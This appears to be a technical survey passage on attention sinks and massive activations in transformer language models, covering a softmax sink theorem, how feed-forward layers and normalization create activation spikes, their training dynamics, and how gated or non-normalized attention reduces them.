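The task imitates a head that outputs nothing until it reaches a token such as an apostrophe. The theorem measures a model by its worst error on any input. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every one-layer softmax model with a worst error below $\eta$ has a sink, meaning that on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of inputs, it gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ at every position except the trigger.

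The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model puts a noticeable weight, at least $c$, on some ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. In a short text, almost nothing else can cancel that token's contribution, so its weight times its value vector must be tiny. This product is also tiny in longer texts, because adding tokens can only lower the softmax weights of those already there. Since the weight is at least $c$, the value vector must be tiny too, with a length of at most $4\eta/c$.

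The head has therefore almost erased the token's content, which it needs at the trigger. If this happens on more than a negligible share of inputs, the erased tokens include two that differ by a fixed amount in a single content channel. When each of them comes just before a trigger at position 3, the two correct answers differ by half that amount, but the model's two outputs are nearly the same in that channel. The model could change how much weight it gives the trigger, but this moves the output in only one direction, and the proof picks a content channel that has little overlap with that direction. For a small enough $\eta$, the model can't be right on both inputs. Only the first token can safely have a value vector near zero, because the task never uses its content.

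The proof relies on only two properties of softmax: the weights add up to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding a token never raises the weights of the others. ReLU attention lacks the first property because it replaces each negative score with zero and divides by the number of tokens after the first, without making the weights sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head that gives a score of 1 to every token except the first when the query is the trigger, and a score of 0 to every token otherwise. This head solves the task exactly and never attends to the first token.

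In the experiments, texts had 16 tokens and 16 channels. One-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention weight on the first token at every position except the trigger, with almost no variation over 1,000 test texts. ReLU models reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on the first token. Models with two layers of two heads and four layers of four heads showed the same contrast, although at least one head in the larger softmax model had no sink.

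The theorem applies to models much simpler than a trained language model, with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, normalization or residual connections. With several heads, one could in principle cancel another's output instead of using a sink. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink in only one layer at one position. It gives no formula for $\eta$, so we can't use it to tell whether a real model's error is low enough for the theorem to apply. The task also excludes heads whose output is useful for every token. The theorem does show that better training alone would not remove every sink from softmax models, at least for heads that must output exactly zero most of the time.

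### Scaling factor or constant bias?

Researchers disagree about what sink tokens do for the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret massive activations as a way to store a constant bias. In LLaMA2-7B, they found that the tokens with massive activations contribute nearly the same vector to the attention output of every token, whatever the input. This contribution is the term $p_i v_s$ in the formula above. They also trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, and massive activations disappeared. Adding a single sink token at the start of the text didn't remove them.

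An and colleagues read the outliers as scaling factors, which corresponds to the term $(1-p_i)\,\bar{o}_i$. They point out that the extra key and value used by Sun, Chen and colleagues change both terms at once. The extra value adds a constant, and the extra key takes weight away from the ordinary tokens. To separate the two effects, they trained five GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps each, on about two billion tokens:

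| Attention variant | Adds a constant vector | Can turn down the ordinary tokens without a sink | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed vector added to the output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned vector added with a weight that depends on the query | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extra key and value inside the softmax | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned multiplier on the whole output | No | Yes | No |

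Outliers remained whenever the ordinary attention weights still had to sum to 1, and disappeared when a head could scale down its output. In the plots, the largest activations were roughly 700 to 1,000 in the first three models and 140 to 200 in the other two. The learned multiplier also removed the outliers from a 120-million-parameter version of LLaMA. Sigmoid attention, which sets each weight separately between 0 and 1, removed them from GPT-2.

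This is strong evidence that scaling, rather than the constant, prevents outliers, at least in small models. It doesn't refute the observation that sinks contribute a constant vector, because a sink can reduce a head's output and add a small fixed vector at the same time. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that in LLaMA2-7B, the sinks' contributions to different tokens had a cosine similarity close to 1. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the result would be the same even if $p_i$ varied widely from token to token.

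An and colleagues also report that the model with the multiplier tolerates weight compression much better than standard GPT-2. With 8-bit weights, its perplexity rose from 26.95 to 29.22, while standard GPT-2's rose from 27.24 to 93.44. After they deleted the smallest half of the weights, its perplexity was 39, compared with 7,236 for standard GPT-2. These tests compress weights and don't directly test low-precision activations.

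### Sinks without large hidden values

The do-nothing account explains why a head would score one token far above the rest. In Ran-Milo's one-layer experiments, no input value exceeds 1 and the sinks still receive nearly all the attention, which shows that the query and key weights alone can produce such a lead. With 16 tokens, a token that scores about 7.3 above the other 15, all tied, gets 99% of the weight. A single entry of that size in the product of the query and key matrices can produce this lead.

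Fesser and colleagues show more generally that a head can give the sink a high attention score through either one dominant direction in the query and key weights or large activations at the sink. When they trained a single head to silence some tokens and copy others, it learned a sink with a near-zero value vector, and its query and key weights developed a dominant direction. Large language models may favour activation spikes because one spike can mark a token for heads in many later layers, but a head doesn't need spikes to do nothing.

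Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that lengthening each head's query and key vectors from 8 to 128 dimensions steadily raised both the share of sinks and the size of the spikes. They attribute this to larger heads having more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others. The need for a head to output almost nothing presumably doesn't change with its size, so that need alone can't determine how strong the sinks and spikes become.

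*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reverses the explanation. It argues that massive activations cause the sinks and that softmax isn't responsible, because sinks consistently appear in the layers after the spikes. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar order, with spikes appearing two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. But the order of layers only shows what happens when a trained model processes a text. Training adjusts all the layers together, so an early layer can learn to write a spike because later heads use it.

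The spikes may have a separate reason. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a proposal that they protect the sink token from large gradients during training. The sink accumulates gradients from the many tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides the gradient by the size of the token's vector, so a very large vector receives a much smaller gradient. When researchers tested this by weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors, the spikes shrank but the sinks remained. If this result holds in large models, the sinks come from the heads' need to do nothing, while the size of the spikes depends on how gradients reach the sink token.

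The do-nothing account also doesn't explain outlier channels. A channel with about the same large value at every token adds about the same amount to every token's attention score, so it can't make one token the sink.

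## How feed-forward layers and normalization create the largest values

In most open models, the largest activations come from one or two feed-forward layers near the start of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how these spikes form and disappear in Llama and Qwen models, then trained many variants of a 7-billion-parameter model to find which design choices the spikes depend on. All the variants used softmax attention, so comparing them shows how much the spikes can change without replacing it.

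### From the first layers to the last

LLaMA2-7B has 64 layers if attention and feed-forward layers are counted separately. Up to layer 3, the tokens that will carry spikes look like any others. Layer 4, a feed-forward layer, then adds values in the thousands to a few of their channels. The layers after it typically add amounts one hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the spikes stay almost constant until layer 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, layer 14 adds the spikes, and layers 70 and 72 (the last) cancel them.

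Raman and colleagues located more precisely where the outliers first appear. In models with gated feed-forward layers, they appear in the product of the two projections, just before $W_{\text{down}}$. In GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers have no gate, they appear in the output of the activation function. Measurements on LLaMA3.2-3B show that ordinary values can combine to produce an outlier. In one test text, no value entering the feed-forward layer exceeded about 16. The largest values in the two projections, −36.5 and 13.7, fell at the same position and multiplied to about −499, while the next largest product was only 37. $W_{\text{down}}$ then copied that product into two channels, with weights of roughly 0.66 and 0.61, which gave values of 328 and 303.

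When the same researchers removed the residual connections from LLaMA-13B and GPT-2, the spikes disappeared from the middle layers and remained only in the layers that wrote them. The cancellation at the end can be nearly exact. In LLaMA3.1-8B, an early layer writes −300.5 into channel 788 at the first token, and the last layer writes +299.75 there.

Feed-forward layers usually cancel the spikes, but for Qwen3-14B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues list only one cancelling layer, and it is an attention layer, number 79 of 80. A softmax attention layer can evidently write a value as large as a spike in one step. The bound on its output allows this when its weights are large enough.

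### The feed-forward layer as a quadratic amplifier

Llama and Qwen models use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU. For a normalized input $h$, which has length $\sqrt d$, it computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Suppose for now that it changes nothing, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Channel $k$ of the output is then

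$$y_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top S_k\, h ,$$

where the symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the weights. The output is quadratic in $h$ because each term multiplies two projections of it.

A symmetric matrix acts separately along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and multiplies by a fixed number, the eigenvalue, along each one. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the matrices of the spike channels have one eigenvalue $\lambda$ far larger than the rest. If $s$ is the matching direction, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $h$, then $s \cdot h = \sqrt d \cos\theta$ and

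$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta .$$

The paper prints the final expression as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, but this omits the square, and the correct form is $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$. With $d$ = 4,096, a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets $4{,}096 \times 0.25 = 1{,}024\lambda$, and a token with a cosine of 0.02 gets about $1.6\lambda$, a ratio of 625. Without the square, the ratio would be only 25.

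A cosine of 0.02 is close to chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine near 1/64. An unrelated token therefore gets an output of about $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 2.5, the token with cosine 0.02 would get about 4 and the aligned token 2,560, which is close to the largest spike in LLaMA2-7B.

The spike channels share nearly the same direction $s$. A token aligned with $s$ therefore produces spikes in all of them together, and the ratios between their values stay fixed because they depend on the eigenvalues. This corresponds to a few unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$, at positions where the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are nearly parallel. When the rows are parallel, the product of their dot products with the input is proportional to a square.

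A ceiling on the output holds even without the approximation. SiLU never increases the size of a number, so

$$\lVert y \rVert \le \sigma(W_{\text{down}})\,\sigma(W_{\text{gate}})\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}})\; d .$$

For LLaMA2-7B, the factor $d$ is 4,096, compared with 362 for an attention layer. As with attention scores, RMSNorm prevents an existing spike from raising this upper bound.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption that SiLU changes nothing by comparing the gate's values before and after SiLU at the first token, in the feed-forward layer that writes the spike.

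| Model | Cosine similarity, before and after SiLU | Length after SiLU, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The assumption roughly holds for LLaMA2-7B and fails badly for the last two, but the quadratic growth doesn't depend on it. Mao and colleagues vary a single channel of $h$, with value $x$, and hold the others fixed. As $x$ grows, SiLU's output approaches zero at every intermediate position whose gate weight on that channel is negative. At the remaining positions, both projections grow in proportion to $x$, so the layer's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed combination of columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. SiLU only has to preserve the few positions that produce the spike, and it can zero out most of the others.

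In LLaMA3.2-1B the relevant channel is 894. It averages about 8.8 at the first token, while the other channels stay below 2 in the example they plot, and a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$ accounts for nearly all of the combination. When they fed the layer random inputs and moved the largest value into channel 894, a spike appeared, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 produced none. They found a similar channel in each of the other five models, though in three of them the value must be strongly negative. The sign matters because of SiLU, whereas a pure square would respond equally to both signs.

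Their claim that this one channel controls the spike is somewhat too strong. They overwrote channel 894 at the first token of LLaMA3.2-1B and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The token normally receives 89% of the attention, and it still did when the channel was set to zero. Its share dropped to 46% only when the channel was set to −7.5 or below. Either other parts of the first token's vector also help to trigger the spike, or the attention sink survives without the spike.

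### Why the first token triggers it

A feed-forward layer processes one token's vector at a time, so it gets information about position only indirectly, through attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is exactly 1 in every head, and the attention layer multiplies its vector by a fixed matrix that is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that this matrix steers the first token towards the trigger direction $s$, whichever word the token is. For later tokens, the attention output also includes information from earlier tokens.

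When each item in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary was placed at the first position, 31,887 of 32,000 produced a spike. The share was at least 98.4% in all seven models tested, but the same items rarely produced spikes later in a text. Most of the items that produced no spike at the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values. The exponential in softmax does not contribute to these first-position spikes, because when there is only one token, any weights that sum to 1 give it a weight of 1.

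Full stops and newlines reach the same direction in more steps. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned scales in RMSNorm, so normalization makes them unusually large. In many early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, so the attention layer again acts on it almost like the fixed matrix. Softmax plays a part here because it has to concentrate the attention weight on the token itself.

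*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes "super neurons" in the feed-forward layer, intermediate positions that respond very strongly to the first token and whose outputs pass through a sparse $W_{\text{down}}$ into a few dominant channels. In Qwen3-4B, the learned scales of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward layer also help produce the large values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* compares the sizes of normalized tokens through the model and finds that the first token looks ordinary until the seventh Transformer block, where its values line up with the largest scales and it becomes much larger than the other tokens. The feed-forward layer still does most of the amplifying, while the normalization affects how large the result becomes.

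### What RMSNorm does to a spike

If one of a token's 4,096 channels holds 2,000 and the other 4,095 hold values of magnitude 1, the token's length is $\sqrt{2000^2 + 4095} \approx 2{,}001$. RMSNorm multiplies every channel by $64/2001 \approx 0.032$, so the spike becomes about 64 and the other values shrink to a magnitude of about 0.03.

A second token with the same spike but unrelated values in the other channels would have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with the first after normalization. Every layer that takes either token as input therefore receives almost the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same effect in LLaMA2-7B, where spike tokens differ before layer 4 and point in nearly the same direction after it.

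The key of such a token is about 64 times a single row $w$ of the key matrix, because the spike channel multiplies only that row. Since $w$ doesn't depend on the text, a head can use the token as a sink in any text. With $d_{\text{head}} = 128$, the token's score is about $64\,(q \cdot w)/\sqrt{128} \approx 5.7\,(q \cdot w)$. If the other tokens score zero, one token among 1,000 needs a score of about 11.5 to get 99% of the attention weight, so a dot product of about 2 is enough. In heads without a sink, the queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens.

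The size of the spike matters little after normalization. In the same example, a spike of 200 would become 61 and a spike of 20,000 would become 64. This difference barely changes the key, so larger spikes hardly strengthen the sinks.

A do-nothing head also needs the sink's value vector to be small, so the value matrix must nearly ignore the spike channel. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, found something close to this pattern when they measured how strongly each weight matrix responds to the spike channels in three Llama-type models and a Qwen3 model. The value matrices, the query matrices and the input matrices of the feed-forward layers responded more weakly to almost all spike channels than to ordinary channels. The key matrix responded only slightly more weakly, although a second measure found a larger reduction.

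The same finding helps explain why the spikes last through so many layers. Any layer could subtract a spike, but a layer that doesn't read the channel can't respond to it. The layers still write to these channels, and in the 1.28-billion-weight model their additions on average reinforced the spike. In training, the weak reading appeared before the feed-forward amplification. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak reading comes earlier in the causal chain, though the order alone can't establish that.

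They also trained versions of that model with matrices that had to respond to every channel. Constraining the value matrix this way raised perplexity from 14.21 to 14.67, while constraining the feed-forward input matrices lowered it to 13.67. The spikes persisted, and other matrices compensated by becoming less responsive.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that a bigger architectural change also failed to prevent the spike. The change splits the residual stream into a part that layers can freely overwrite and a protected part that they can only add to. The model makes its predictions from the protected part alone. In models with 160 and 290 million weights, the protected part still developed the usual spike at the first token, in a fixed channel.

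Normalization has a more direct role in outlier channels. In the models that Raman and colleagues tested, these channels first appeared after the first normalization. The learned scales created new outlier channels, while dividing by the token's size did not. Replacing the extreme scales in LLaMA3.2-3B with the average scale raised perplexity from 7.8 to 11.4, while replacing the same number of random scales raised it only to 7.9. These outlier channels are in the vector that a layer reads. Outlier channels in the residual stream itself may have a different function, and Qiu and colleagues propose that they rescale the rest of the token's vector.

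### Changing the design of a 7-billion-weight model

The baseline of Sun, Canziani and colleagues has the same layout as LLaMA2-7B. They report training it from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. (The settings they list, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong.) Each variant changes one thing:

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Peak activation |
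|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: SwiGLU, RMSNorm before each layer, weight decay 0.1 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU feed-forward layers (no gate) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward layers | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
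| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The feed-forward results support amplification, but they suggest it doesn't need a quadratic form. A GeLU layer applies one projection, a smooth function that mostly blocks negative inputs, and a second projection. Unlike SwiGLU, it never multiplies two projections together, but its peak is nearly as high. Both layers can respond strongly to one direction and suppress others. A linear layer can't be as selective, because a weight that amplifies the trigger direction also amplifies every other token in proportion to its alignment with that direction. The linear layer's peak is a fifth of the baseline's and,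 as in the attention-only model, builds up over many layers.

Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm to each layer's output before it joins the residual stream. This limits each layer's contribution to any channel to 64 times a learned scale. The peak falls by a factor of seven, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changes. Another version normalizes only the queries and keys at the input, and the peak falls to 92. From this, the researchers infer that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys.

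DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each channel separately. One huge channel can no longer shrink all the others, so a spike no longer helps make a constant key. The peak activation is 153, and more heads have attention sinks than in the baseline. The model still uses the first token as a reference point, but by other means.

Every variant in the table uses softmax attention, yet the peaks range from 92 to 42,365, a factor of about 460. Attention still affects the peaks, because adding input-dependent gates to the softmax heads reduced both sinks and spikes in the same study.

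### Sinks without spikes, and spikes with few sinks

The variants with changed normalization show that attention sinks can form without activation spikes. In the DynamicTanh model, 61% of heads have a sink, and the peak activation is 153. The attention-only model has the highest share of heads with sinks in the table, but its peak activation is only 637.

Experiments with training context length provide evidence in the other direction. The researchers changed which positions in a text counted towards the training loss. When short contexts counted, between 42% and 46% of heads had sinks, whether the maximum length was 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. When only positions from 1,024 onwards counted, the share dropped to 13% or less, while the peak rose about tenfold. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when a prediction depends on nearby words.

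This second half is less certain. The study measures sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and the models in question were never trained to predict anything that early. Their low share of sinks may partly be due to testing them outside the range they were trained for. The paper also doesn't explain why the peaks grew so much, and it gives only one figure per variant.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also say that spike size varies largely independently of the share of sinks. Their learning-rate results are weak evidence for this, because the two rose and fell together. As the learning rate rose from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, the share of sinks went from 19% to 46% and spike size from 1,447 to 3,818, and both fell at the highest rate. Adding heads also increased both. Changes to weight decay and training length separate the two much more clearly. Without weight decay, spike size tripled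 and sinks became rarer, while twice as much training halved spike size and made sinks more common.

### How spikes grow during training

Massive activations are absent when training starts. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training checkpoints. The ratio often peaked early and then declined, and the curves differed between shallow, middle and deep layers. One formula with a logarithm and an exponential decay fitted the curves with an average $R^2$ of 0.984.

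The ratio of the spike to the median can mislead because the median also changes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* examines a 51-million-weight model in which this ratio rose steadily to about 400 at one layer. The spike peaked around step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median shrank faster.

Why training should favour large values at all is less obvious, since RMSNorm hides their size from every later layer. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, proposed the explanation that large values shield the sink token from the gradients it accumulates. If token $t$ gives the sink a weight $a_{ts}$, the gradient on the sink's value vector is

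$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_t a_{ts}\, g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$'s output. In the example with a spike of 2,000, the token's root-mean-square size is 31 instead of 1, so RMSNorm makes the gradient reaching the residual stream about 31 times smaller.

To test this, they multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + C)$, with a learned constant $C$. The factor is close to 1 for ordinary value vectors and close to 0 for the small ones at a sink, so it blocks most of the sink's gradient. In models with about 100 and 300 million weights, this change shrank the spikes without removing the sinks. The result fits their explanation, but the change also pushes small value vectors closer to zero. This makes it easier for a head to do nothing, which might by itself reduce the need for spikes.

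*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* adds that the protection depends on the size of the token's whole vector. Removing the largest channel in the 51-million-weight model changed the vector's root-mean-square size by only about 5%, and the gradient changed by the amount this predicts. However, the largest channel in that small model isn't much larger than the next few, whereas in a fully trained larger model it is.

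The same experiments show what stops the growth. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the spike channel, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\tilde g$ the gradient after the optimizer AdamW has rescaled it. Each update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda_{\text{wd}}\, w),$$

so the weights grow while the push from $\tilde g$ exceeds the pull of $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$. In the proposed model, the spike peaks when the two balance. The researchers tried decay strengths from 0.05 to 0.4 and found that stronger decay made the peak come earlier and lower. Its height varied roughly as $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{wd}}}$, which means that four times the decay halves the peak. They chose the strength of the growth term to match this measurement, so the model describes the square-root law without independently predicting it. The law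 agrees in direction with the jump to 12,275 in the 7-billion-weight model without weight decay.

A more direct test restarted training near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. At a constant learning rate, the spike levelled off but did not fall. The later decline of the spikes remains unexplained, because at the usual decay strength the weights that produce them grew in length from 10.8 to 11.5 while the resulting activation got smaller.

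Which channels carry the spikes depends largely on chance during training. Three runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no channel in common among their top three. In the run studied most closely, the top three channels were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the first token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% by the end. The channels can also substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08.

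## Softmax attention with gates, learned sinks or no sum-to-one rule

Every design in this section keeps pairwise attention, in which each token scores all the tokens before it, but gives a head another way to output nothing. If heads form sinks and spikes because softmax weights must sum to 1, both should shrink in these designs, even though the feed-forward layers can still amplify activations.

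### How a gate supplies the missing zero

A gated head multiplies its softmax average $o_i$ by a gate $g_i$:

$$\tilde{o}_i = g_i \odot o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized vector of the current token and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate $g_i$ can hold one number for the whole head or one for each channel of its output.

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ never reaches zero but approaches it quickly. The gate lets through 1% of the output at $z = -4.6$ and 0.1% at $z = -6.9$. To reach 1% with a sink, a softmax head that attends to 1,000 tokens needs a score lead of about 11.5 and a sink with a tiny value vector. The gate needs neither, and the value of $z$ it needs doesn't grow with the length of the text.

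A learned sink is a gate in disguise. Suppose a head adds a constant $e^b$ to the softmax denominator and attaches no value vector to it. With $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$, the new weight of token $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^b} = A_j\,\sigma(\ln Z - b),$$

as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves. The head keeps its ordinary softmax weights and scales all of them by the same gate. But the attention scores set this gate. To close it to 1%, $\ln Z$ must be 4.6 below $b$. If 1,000 tokens all score $s$, then $\ln Z = s + 6.9$, so $s$ must be 11.5 below $b$. That is the same lead that a sink token needs. A learned sink therefore doesn't narrow the range of scores, but no real token has to carry the high one.

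### Which gates remove sinks and spikes

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared over 30 variants of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights and an ordinary model with 1.7 billion. The gates were placed on the queries, the keys, the values, each head's output, or the layer's output after $W_O$. Gates on the values or on the heads' outputs lowered perplexity by more than 0.2. Gates in the other three positions changed it by less than 0.05.

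For the mixture-of-experts model, they also measured how much attention the first token received:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Peak, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Head output, one per channel | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Head output, one per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Head output, shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
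| Values | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Head output, same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Head output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is the most direct test of the do-nothing account. This gate can halve a head's output but can't bring it close to zero, and the sink and the spikes stay almost as large as without a gate. Perplexity still improved, so avoiding sinks can't be the only benefit of gating. The researchers attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$, which otherwise act as a single matrix of limited rank.

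Gating the values shrank the peak eightfold but left much of the sink. A value gate depends on the token being attended to, not on the querying token. It can erase the sink's value vector, but it can't turn a head off for one query and leave it on for the next, so the head still needs a sink for its attention weight. The smaller peak suggests that spikes normally help keep the sink's value vector small, although the study didn't test this.

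Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer version of the 1.7-billion-weight model, doubling the learning rate raised the ungated model's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated model's rose only from 7.29 to 7.33. Gated models also performed better when the researchers extended their context to 128,000 tokens, scoring 59 on a long-text benchmark against 32 for ungated models.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the test on their 7-billion-weight model, in which 46% of heads have a sink and the peak activation is 3,818. Each cell below gives the share of heads with a sink, followed by the peak:

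| Gate depends on | One gate per channel | One gate per head | One gate per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current hidden vector | 4.5%; 202 | 6.4%; 186 | 31.2%; 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | 42.2%; 1,922 | 41.3%; 1,884 | 44.3%; 1,797 |

Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all six models, compared with 10.1 without a gate. A gate that depended only on the token's position left 41% of heads with sinks and a peak of 1,755. A gate that depended only on the token's identity left 31% and 1,966. The token's identity isn't enough because whether a head has something to contribute depends on the context. The researchers conclude that a sink is an implicit gate, which the model stops using when it has an explicit one.

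Both studies found that a gate shared by all heads fails to remove the sinks. The Qwen model still put 30% of its attention on the first token, and 31% of heads in the 7-billion-weight model still had a sink. These percentages measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. In both cases, the sinks probably remain because a shared gate has to stay open whenever any head has useful output to add. The fixed gates also roughly halved the peak in the 7-billion-weight model without much effect on sinks, which the do-nothing account doesn't explain.

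### Direct measurements in gated models

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, asked why a gate weakens a sink and doesn't simply shrink everything. They describe a sink as a heavy column in the matrix $A$ of attention weights. If the value vectors pointed in random directions, the similarity between the tokens' outputs would on average be proportional to

$$A A^\top = \sum_j a_j a_j^\top ,$$

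where $a_j$ is column $j$. An ordinary column is small nearly everywhere. A sink's column is large in almost every row, so its term dominates the sum and the outputs of many tokens share one strong component.

Suppose that this component has strength $s_i$ at token $i$, with $\sum_i s_i^2 = 1$, and points in the direction $u$ across channels. The gate keeps a fraction

$$\alpha = \sum_i s_i^2\, \lVert g_i \odot u \rVert^2 \le 1$$

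of its energy. The inequality holds because no gate value exceeds 1, so it applies equally to components that have nothing to do with sinks. The measurements show only limited selectivity. In a Qwen model with about a billion weights, the gate kept 4.7% of the energy of the components most aligned with sinks and 4.4% of the energy of the least aligned. A difference appeared only after the researchers rescaled every channel to the same spread, when the figures became 74% and 95%.

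The gate also multiplies each term in the sum of gradients that reaches the sink's value vector, so a nearly closed gate blocks most of that term. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with and without a gate. The first token's value gradient was 25 times the average of the other tokens' without the gate and 5.7 times with it. When they left the gate out of the gradient calculation in a trained model and kept everything else fixed, the gradient rose.

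According to Chen and Yao, spikes grow because they shield the sink from accumulated gradients. A gate removes the need for a sink and also reduces those gradients, so the disappearance of spikes in gated models doesn't show whether the need for a sink or the gradients produced them.

The drop in peak activations is large. The Qwen comparison uses a pair of models that the Qwen team released with its 2025 study:

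| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, about 1 billion weights: peak averaged over layers | 11,840 | 87 |
| Qwen, about 1 billion weights: largest single value | 17,536 | 378 |
| Pythia-410M: peak averaged over layers | 320 | 67 |

The value of 17,536 was at the first token in layer 8. Over 56 checkpoints of the Pythia training run, the ungated model's average peak rose from 8.7 to 320, while the gated model's never exceeded 69.4. The researchers used only sixteen texts of 512 tokens, so longer or more varied texts could produce higher peaks. They also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, in which gating cut attention to the first token by a factor of thirteen, but they don't report peak activations for them.

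Gating weakens sinks but does not always remove them. In one test, the input had an end-of-text marker three quarters of the way through. The marker was the gated model's strongest sink in 99% of cases, but it received 8.6% of the attention, compared with 23.7% in the ungated model.

### Attention weights that don't sum to 1

A more direct change is to drop the sum-to-one rule. Unnormalized sigmoid attention outputs $\sum_j \sigma(s_{ij})\,v_j$, so all its weights can be near zero at once.

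*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared this with softmax and several alternatives in models of about 60 million weights. ELU + 1 is a smooth function that equals $e^x$ for negative $x$ and $x + 1$ for positive $x$.

| How a score becomes a weight | Divided by the sum of weights? | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
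| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
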